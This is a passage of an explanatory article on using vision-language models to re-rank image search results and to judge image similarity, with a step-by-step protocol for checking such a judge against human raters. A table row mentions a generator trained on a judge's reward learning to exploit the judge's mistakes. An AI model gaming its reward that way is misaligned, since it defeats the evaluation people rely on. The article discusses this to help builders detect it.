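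Some systems try to avoid both problems. *SQUARE* (2025) shows the VLM all the candidates together and ranks them in a single pass. This is fast, but the model has to handle many pictures in one prompt, and their order may affect the result. *UniCVR* (2026) scores candidates separately but stops early on easy queries, so only hard ones use many requests.

Scoring each candidate separately takes little compute, but the scores often tie. A scale from 0 to 10 has 11 possible scores, so 100 candidates average about nine per score. The high scores usually have more candidates than that, because the fast search has already removed most of the pictures that deserve a low score. Suppose six mirrors score 10 and only one is the right part. If the program breaks ties at random, the right one comes first in one search out of six.

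Many sorting programs instead leave tied items in their earlier order. The six mirrors then stay in the order the fast search gave them, even though re-ranking was meant to correct that order.

Tharwat and colleagues used token probabilities as scores, which made exact ties rare. They also combined each score with the similarity from the fast search, using a fixed weight of 0.5. *R3G* (2026), a system that fetches pictures to help answer questions, also combines the scores from its two stages, so its ranking reflects both a picture's general relevance and whether it supplies enough evidence for an answer.

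Averaging the fast search's score with the re-ranker's can correct errors made by either. Suppose the fast search gives a wrong mirror 0.84 and the right one 0.80, and the re-ranker gives them 0.30 and 0.90. The averages are 0.57 and 0.85, so the right mirror ranks first. But if the re-ranker can't tell the mirrors apart and gives both 0.90, the averages are 0.87 and 0.85, and the wrong mirror still ranks first.

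Pairwise choices avoid ties but can form cycles. A judge may prefer A to B because of its colour, B to C because of its shape, and C to A because of its background.

The winner then depends on which pair the program compares first. Suppose it compares two pictures, then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins but then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins but then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins but then loses to B. Any of the three can finish first, and the user sees no sign that the judge was inconsistent.

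Random errors also cause cycles. If the true order is A, B, C and each verdict is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, there are two ways to get a cycle. Either only the verdict on A and C is wrong, or that verdict is right and the other two are wrong:

P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

A judge that errs 10% of the time produces a cycle in 9% of groups of three. A list of 100 candidates contains 161,700 such groups, so about 14,500 of them would be cycles. Ranking the candidates by their total number of wins lets many of these errors cancel out, but the judge must compare every pair.

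### The order of the results can change the answer

People using a search engine can look at the first few pictures and skip the wrong ones, but a VLM that gets the results in its prompt, as in retrieval-augmented generation, may miss the right item or rely on a wrong one.

*Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested how the position of the right item affects accuracy, using charts, short texts, and mixtures of pictures and text. In the chart test, each prompt contained a question, one chart with the answer and two without it. GPT-4o answered correctly 73.3% of the time when the right chart came first, 70.6% when it was in the middle and 81.3% when it came last. With text passages, it did best when the right one came first, at 50.8%, compared with 45.1% in the middle and 46.8% at the end.

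Not all of the paper's results fit the consistent U-shaped pattern it describes, in which accuracy is lowest when the right item is in the middle. Llama 3.2's accuracy on charts fell steadily, from 22.6% with the right chart first to 20.2% with it last.

Position appeared to matter more in longer lists. When the list grew from three charts to 20, the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst positions rose from 10.7 to 15.2 points, and Qwen2-VL's rose from 3.2 to 13.7. Part of this growth may be noise, because the highest and lowest of 20 measurements tend to be further apart than the highest and lowest of three.

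Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, found larger effects with text passages. Each question was about a photograph, but the answer came from a passage based on Wikipedia. They kept the same ten passages in the prompt and moved only the correct one. Across three open VLMs and two sets of questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher when the correct passage came first than when it came last.

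| Model, on one set of questions | Right passage first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.7% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 47.8% | 40.5% | 37.3% |

When the right passage appeared late in the list, the models often took an answer from a wrong one. One model was asked who operates the main station in Dresden and named the operator of Munich's underground, an answer it took from the passage at the top of the list.

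That passage was also the one the search had ranked most relevant, so its content might have misled the model more than its position. To test this, Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the wrong passages. Position had the stronger effect. The model took its answer 73 times from the least relevant passage, which now came first, and only seven times from the most relevant one, which was now near the end.

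Removing the photograph did not shrink the gap, so the result is about how VLMs read text and may not apply to retrieved pictures. GPT-4o did best with charts when the right chart came last, so developers can't assume that putting the right item first is best for every model and kind of evidence.

Moving a passage from last place to first is a bigger change than most re-rankers make. On 254 questions whose right passage was already among the top ten, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.6% with the passages in the search's original order. Moving the right passage to first place, as a perfect re-ranker would, raised the score to 50.8%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Moving it to last place lowered the score to 42.1%, a clear loss. A serious re-ranking mistake could therefore lower the score more than a correct re-ranking raises it.

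Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that improving the search or the order of its results does little for a model like this. Their test of perfect re-ranking left out questions whose right passage was below the top ten, where a re-ranker could help most by bringing it into the prompt. For 142 of 496 questions on one benchmark, the search's top 50 contained no right passage, which neither re-ranking nor a better reader of the prompt could fix. They also conclude that the usual measure, the share of questions with a right passage anywhere in the list, is the wrong one. A builder needs to know both how often the right item reaches the list and how often it comes first.

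### When similar models search and judge

VLMs also grade search results, and developers use the grades to help decide which system to use. A judge's errors may therefore favour one system over another.

In January 2024, Yang and Lin ran an early test of this, reported in *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation* (2024). The task was to find images to illustrate sections of Wikipedia articles, so the graders compared images with text. Human assessors had graded 9,818 section–image pairs as not relevant, related or relevant. GPT-4V, two versions of LLaVA and CLIP graded the same pairs, and Yang and Lin used each set of grades to rank 16 search systems.

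They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Sixteen systems form 120 pairs. GPT-4V's τ of 0.40 on the main measure means that it put 84 pairs in the same order as the human grades and reversed the other 36. CLIP's τ was 0.20. An older text search experiment found a τ of about 0.90 between two sets of human grades, so GPT-4V was a poor substitute for people.

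Agreement on individual images was even weaker. The counts that Yang and Lin published show that GPT-4V gave the same grade as the assessors to 45.0% of the pairs. Random grading with the same totals would have matched 40.2%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

κ = (0.450 − 0.402) / (1 − 0.402) = 0.08

Part of the disagreement comes from how GPT-4V's scores, from 1 to 100, were converted into grades. Scores in the top quarter counted as relevant, but the assessors had found only 8% of the images relevant, so some disagreement was unavoidable.

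The judges also favoured search systems based on CLIP. These systems scored about 11% lower than the others under human grades, but 94% higher under GPT-4V's grades and almost four times as high under CLIP's own. Yang and Lin suggest that GPT-4V and LLaVA share this preference because they use CLIP to process images. LLaVA does, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's design, so the explanation is less certain for that model.

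A weakness shared by the search and the judge would produce this kind of bias. If a fast search confuses a white plate and black chair with a black plate and white chair, and the judge makes the same mistake, the judge counts the wrong picture as a success, and a system that avoids the mistake scores no higher for it.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested the problem directly, though only with text. Eight re-rankers graded search results, including their own, and tended to rate their own highest, followed by those of other models in the same family. None of the image search studies described here ran the same experiment, but the cause, shared errors, could also arise in image search.

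PinPoint may have a milder form of this bias. It kept a picture as a right or wrong answer only if GPT-5, Claude and Gemini all agreed on it, and people then checked the answers. Removing the pictures that the models disagreed about may make the test easier for a VLM re-ranker than an ordinary search.

Later judges have agreed more closely with people, at least after training. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 800,000 human grades from Pinterest. The model receives a text query and a result's picture, title, description and other text, and grades the result from 1 to 5. It gave the same grade as people 82.9% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.51.

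A model that received a generated caption instead of the picture matched people's grades 80.8% of the time, so most of the information needed for these grades was available as text. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge compares pictures.

Off-the-shelf judges can fall well short of experts. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of search in engineering drawings and documents, found a weighted kappa of 0.31 between a group of model judges and the human consensus, compared with 0.49 to 0.69 between individual people. Even so, the same search system came first under both the model and the human grades.

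A judge can be wrong about individual results and still compare two systems correctly if its errors affect both equally. Pinterest uses its judge to compare versions of its search on the same queries. The quality score for each query runs from 0.2 to 1 and gives the top results most weight. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues found that the judge's grades made this score 0.021 too high on average, but the average error in the difference between two versions' scores was zero to three decimal places.

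This works only if the bias is the same for both versions. Suppose the old version's true score is 0.90 and the new one's is 0.91. A judge that adds 0.02 to both still gives the correct gain of 0.01. But if the new version uses a re-ranker that makes the same errors as the judge, the judge might add 0.04 to the new version's score and only 0.02 to the old one's. The measured gain would then be 0.03, three times the real one, and grading more queries with the same judge would not correct it.

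## How to check a judge before relying on it

A judge's performance depends on the images, the aspect of similarity being judged, the form of the question and the model version. Published results therefore can't show whether a judge will work on a new task, and anyone who plans to rely on one has to test it on their own images. Each step below includes a result that should stop the work until the problem is fixed.

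### 1. Decide what the judge is for

Before testing the judge, the builder should write down its role, the aspect of the images it has to compare and the consequences of a wrong answer. The role determines which errors to count.

| Role | Harm from wrong verdicts | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two editing programs | The weaker program wins | Errors on each program's output separately |
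| Re-ranking search results | The right picture drops out of sight | How often the right picture is in the top five, before and after re-ranking |
| Approving edits | Bad edits reach customers | Bad edits approved and good edits rejected |
| Training reward | The generator learns to exploit the judge's mistakes | Human ratings of the generator's output after training |

Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a company has a judge check 10,000 edited car photographs a month for unwanted changes in pose, and 5% of the edits contain one. The judge catches 80% of the bad edits and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. As a result, 100 bad edits get through, and staff must review 1,350 flagged edits, of which only 400 are bad. The judge is correct on 89.5% of the edits, while a program that approved everything would be correct on 95%. The judge may still be worth having if missing a bad edit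 costs the company much more than a minute of staff time.

The builder should decide now which error rates are acceptable, because it is tempting to relax them after seeing the results. The builder should stop if nobody can explain what counts as a difference in the chosen aspect, or if mistakes are so serious that a person would have to check every verdict anyway.

### 2. Collect human labels

The test images should be a random sample from the real task, since a judge can do well on generated pictures and worse on the output of real programs. Several people should label each item, because one person's answer may not match what most people would say.

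The dataset by Wang and colleagues, which has five raters per question and a "can't tell" option, is a good example to follow. The researchers left out forced choices that ended in a tie. A builder should count unclear and tied cases before dropping them, because the judge will still face similar ones in use.

It also helps to record who gave each answer, randomize the order of the candidates, and set aside half of the items for a final test.

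The builder should stop if the raters barely agree. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. When raters must choose between two answers that are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so an alpha of 0.2 means that two people agree about 60% of the time. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends an alpha of at least 0.2 before testing whether a model can replace raters. Two of its image datasets reached only 0.12. Low agreement may mean that the question is vague, in which case the builder should rewrite it and collect new labels.

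### 3. Check whose judgments the labels represent

Raters can agree closely and still disagree with the people who will use the system. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five mainland Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered questions about taste and custom for 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, using a scale from 1 to 5. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience store food with low quality, while people in China tend to see it as fresh and reliable.

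Alpha was 0.86 among the American raters and 0.74 among the Chinese raters. But the two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognized which culture each image came from, so they disagreed about how to evaluate the images, not about what the images showed.

Six VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were closer to the Chinese ratings than to the American ones, with average errors of 1.03 and 1.37 points. One reason is that the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese raters usually gave the higher ratings on the disputed items. Telling the models to answer as an American helped only partly. Adding five rated examples to the prompt moved the models slightly further from the American ratings of Chinese images, even when the examples came from American raters.

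Lee and colleagues chose many of the items because they expected the groups to disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary images. It would probably also be smaller for an aspect like pose than for one like style or formality.

Pooling the raters would hide such a gap. If American raters give an image 2 and Chinese raters give it 4, the average is 3. A judge that rates it 3 seems perfect, although it is a point away from both groups. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. **The judge fails this check if** it matches one group of intended users much better than another.

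### 4. Compare the judge with people and with a cheaper measure

The builder can now run the judge on the labelled items and compare its agreement with people to the human consensus, corrected so that no person's vote counts twice. The builder should also test LPIPS, DreamSim or the cosine similarity from an image encoder on the same items. If one of these does as well as the VLM, it is usually the better choice, because it takes less compute and gives the same score whichever image comes first.

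Small differences between judges may be due to chance. Suppose a judge picks the same image as most raters in 140 of 200 forced choices, or 70%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions someone could have asked. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from sample to sample, is then

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032

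The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 points, so the judge's true agreement could plausibly be from 64% to 76%.

Now suppose a rival judge scores 73% on a different set of 200 questions. Its standard error is 0.031, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.032² + 0.031²) = 0.045

The rival's lead is therefore 3 points, with a margin of almost 9 points either way. This is no evidence that it is better.

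Testing both judges on the same 200 questions gives a more precise comparison, because some questions are easy for both and others are hard for both. The results might look like this:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge right** | 133 | 7 |
| **First judge wrong** | 13 | 47 |

The scores are still 70% and 73%, but the judges differ on only 20 questions. If each question counts as 1 when only the rival is right, −1 when only the first judge is right, and 0 otherwise, the standard error of the average is

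√((20/200 − 0.03²) / 200) = 0.022

This halves the margin, to 4.4 points. The rival's lead is still too small to rule out chance. At these rates, a 3-point lead would exceed the margin with about 420 shared questions, compared with about 1,740 for each judge on separate sets. With 420 shared questions, a true lead of 3 points would pass the test only about half the time, and raising that to 80% would take about twice as many questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparisons as a general practice, because they add precision at no extra cost.

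The formula for a single judge assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. When the builder scores answers by human agreement, a judge can get partial credit, such as 0.6 when three of five raters chose the same image as the judge. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n.

Related questions also make the true margin of error larger. If the 200 questions use only 50 reference photographs, four questions each, then one difficult photograph may cause four errors. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as 50 independent questions, and the margin grows from 6 points to 13. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large on real tests of language models.

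The check stops if the judge's lead over the cheaper measure is within the margin. The builder can then use the cheaper measure or collect more labels.

### 5. Test whether the judge could replace a rater

Individual people often disagree with the majority, so a judge that does the same may still be as useful as one more human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced the alt-test to check this. It requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

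The test leaves out one rater at a time. On each item, it compares the model's answer and the excluded rater's answer with those of the remaining raters, and whichever matches more of them does better. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the excluded rater, and ρ_h the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that rater if the data show, beyond what chance would explain, that

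ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

The constant ε allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests at once.

Suppose three crowd workers answer 100 forced choices. When the test leaves out one of them, Ana, the model does better than Ana on 12 items, worse on 14 and equally well on 74. So ρ_f is 0.86 and ρ_h is 0.88, which puts the model 2 points behind, well within the allowance of 10. But the test also has to consider how much the results vary between items. The standard deviation of the item-by-item differences is 0.51, which gives

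t = (0.02 − 0.10) / (0.51 / √100) = −1.6

If the model were really 10 points behind Ana, a result this favourable to it would occur about 6% of the time. That is just above the usual limit of 5%, so the model does not beat Ana. With 200 items and the same rates, the probability would fall to 1.4%, and the model would beat her. In Calderon and colleagues' data, models that could pass with an allowance of 0.1 typically needed 100 to 150 items.

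A pass applies only to the aspect tested. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on aspects involving colour, but they had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. The result also depends on the raters, since a model can pass more easily when they are careless. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting how well the raters agreed with each other.

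The alt-test also requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical with crowd workers. AltRA-Test, from November 2026, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human answers each, replaces one answer per item with the model's, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if disagreement grows by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

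Omar, Dror and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used whichever prompt worked best. The second figure is probably too high, because the prompts were chosen after the results were known.

A model that fails the check should not replace people, but it may still be useful for a smaller job, such as sorting cases for human review. A pass doesn't rule out mistakes that the model shares with the raters, so the builder still needs control items with known answers.

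### 6. Run control items

Controls are questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, or changes that should leave the answer alone.

| Control | Expected result | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| The same file twice | The highest score | Scores regularly fall below it |
| Unrelated photographs | Low scores | They often score higher than real matches |
| Images in swapped order | The same verdict | Verdicts change more often than the role allows |
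| Reworded prompt | The same verdict | Verdicts change much more than when the same prompt runs twice |
| Images withheld | Accuracy at chance | Accuracy stays well above chance |
| Two aspects that favour different images | The choice follows the named aspect | The choice stays the same |

For the last control, the reference image could show a red car facing right, and the two candidates a red car facing left and a blue car facing right. The judge should pick the red candidate when asked about colour and the blue one when asked about direction.

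Passing a small number of items is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. If a judge passes all 50 items of one kind, its true failure rate on that kind could be as high as 6%, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of items.

Running the test again without the images shows whether the judge can get the answer from something else, such as a caption or file name in the prompt. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines an Image Reliance Score as accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. A judge that gets 70% of forced choices right with the images and 50% without them has a score of 20 points. If it gets 65% right without them, its score is only 5 points, and the test measures something other than vision.

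Another way to check whether a judge uses the images is to edit one of them so that the right answer changes. But *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that a judge that can't perceive the edit gets the same low score as one that ignores the images. If the verdict doesn't change, the builder should also ask the judge directly about the edited detail.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a judge's answers. In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025), Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two generated images people would prefer, wording the question in different ways. GPT-4o was right 66.7% of the time on average with a randomly chosen prompt, and 81.2% of the time with the prompt that did best on 20 labelled pairs. Rewording the prompt had much less effect on the order of GPT-4o's scores in the rock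 study by Sanders and colleagues.

Material that a judge should ignore can still change its answers. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, September 2026) introduced the Misleading-Image Stress Test (MIST). Thirteen VLMs read 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket" and labelled how literal or figurative each phrase was. Their instructions were to decide from the sentence alone and ignore any image. Adding an image that fitted the meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Deleting the instruction to ignore the image, but keeping the image, changed only 11.6%.

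The models' overall agreement with people was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a fitting one and 54.7% with a misleading one. It barely changed because the images made some answers right and others wrong, and these changes largely cancelled out.

MIST involves labelling text, so its 20% figure may not apply to judging image similarity, but a builder should still test the judge with everything its prompt will contain in use, including logos, captions and earlier messages. A pass applies only to the combination of model, prompt and surrounding material that was tested, and it also depends on the raters. At the recommended allowances, two of the thirteen models passed the alt-test against one group of three raters, and none passed against another.

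### 7. Choose a remedy that fits the failure

If the order of the images changes the verdicts, the builder can run both orders and average the scores or send disagreements to a person. If the judge correctly answers a direct question about an aspect of the images but its scores don't reflect that aspect, the prompt probably needs to name it more clearly.

A judge that is often wrong when it is most confident needs to be calibrated. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Calibration helps a builder decide which cases to send to people. Suppose a well-calibrated judge has 95% confidence in 60 verdicts and 65% in another 40. It should make about 3 mistakes in the first group and 14 in the second, so having people check only the second group would catch most of the errors.

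Slyman and colleagues' method improves calibration by combining the answers to several prompts. It first sorts unlabelled images into groups that look alike, using CLIP embeddings. It then uses a few labelled pairs to learn how much weight each prompt deserves in each group. The training favours prompts that gave the human answer a high probability, but keeps the weights spread out unless the evidence for one prompt is strong. The final probability of an answer y for an input x is

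p(y | x) ≈ Σ over groups z of p(z | x) × Σ over prompts a of w(z, a) × p(y | x, a)

where p(z | x) is how strongly the input belongs to group z, w(z, a) is the weight of prompt a in that group, and p(y | x, a) is the probability that the model gives the answer under that prompt.

For example, suppose an input belongs 80% to a group of photographs and 20% to a group of drawings. Prompt A gives the left image a 70% chance of being better, and prompt B gives it 40%. If the photograph group weights A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, its estimate is 67%. If the drawing group weights A at 0.3 and B at 0.7, its estimate is 49%. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 49%, or about 63%.

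The table shows results for GPT-4o with 10 prompts and 20 labelled pairs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 66.7% | 26.0 points |
| Best prompt on the labelled pairs | 81.2% | 12.7 points |
| Plain average of all prompts | 80.4% | 14.2 points |
| Weighted prompts, without image groups | 81.0% | 11.4 points |
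| Weighted prompts, with image groups | 82.0% | 9.1 points |

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from not relying on a random prompt, and a plain average needs no labels. The image groups mainly improve calibration. Some overconfidence remained with the method. On pairs where neither image should have been preferable, confidence averaged about 70% when it should have been 50%. The method also takes ten requests per verdict and requires access to the model's probabilities. Slyman and colleagues tested it on preferences between generated images, so a builder would have to check that it also works for similarity.

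Fine-tuning on human labels makes sense when the judge keeps making the same mistakes despite a better prompt. It requires a model whose weights the builder can change, raters who agree reasonably well, and enough use to justify the cost. Wang and colleagues trained TPIPS on 938,960 votes covering many aspects, though a fifth of the votes produced most of the gain. A narrow task may need far less data, since Kim and colleagues achieved a ten-point gain with only about 1,300 questions. Running a fine-tuned model also lets the builder control when it changes, which an online service does not allow.

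**Stop if** no remedy brings the errors below the limits from the first step. The judge should then have a smaller role, or none.

### 8. Re-test on fresh items and after every change

A builder who tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best will overestimate its agreement. Suppose ten prompts all have a true agreement of 70%. On 200 questions, the best of them would score about 75% by luck alone if their errors were independent. The gap would be smaller in practice, because the prompts share the same questions and model, but the score would still be too high. The builder should therefore test the final configuration on the items set aside at the start. The builder should **stop if** it misses the limits there, even if it met them on the earlier items.

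The same items can show whether a new model version is safe to adopt. A newer version is not always better, as Feizi and colleagues found with successive versions of GPT-4o. The builder should run the old and new versions on the same questions and repeat the control items. The same test is needed after any change to the prompt, the image size or the way the system combines answers.

MIST shows that a fifth of a judge's answers can change while its agreement with people stays the same, so comparing overall scores is not enough. The builder should also list the answers that changed and have people look at a sample of them. Labeling a few dozen new items from real use every month also helps, because the kinds of images can change even when the model does not, and repeated tuning against the old items gradually makes them less useful as a test.
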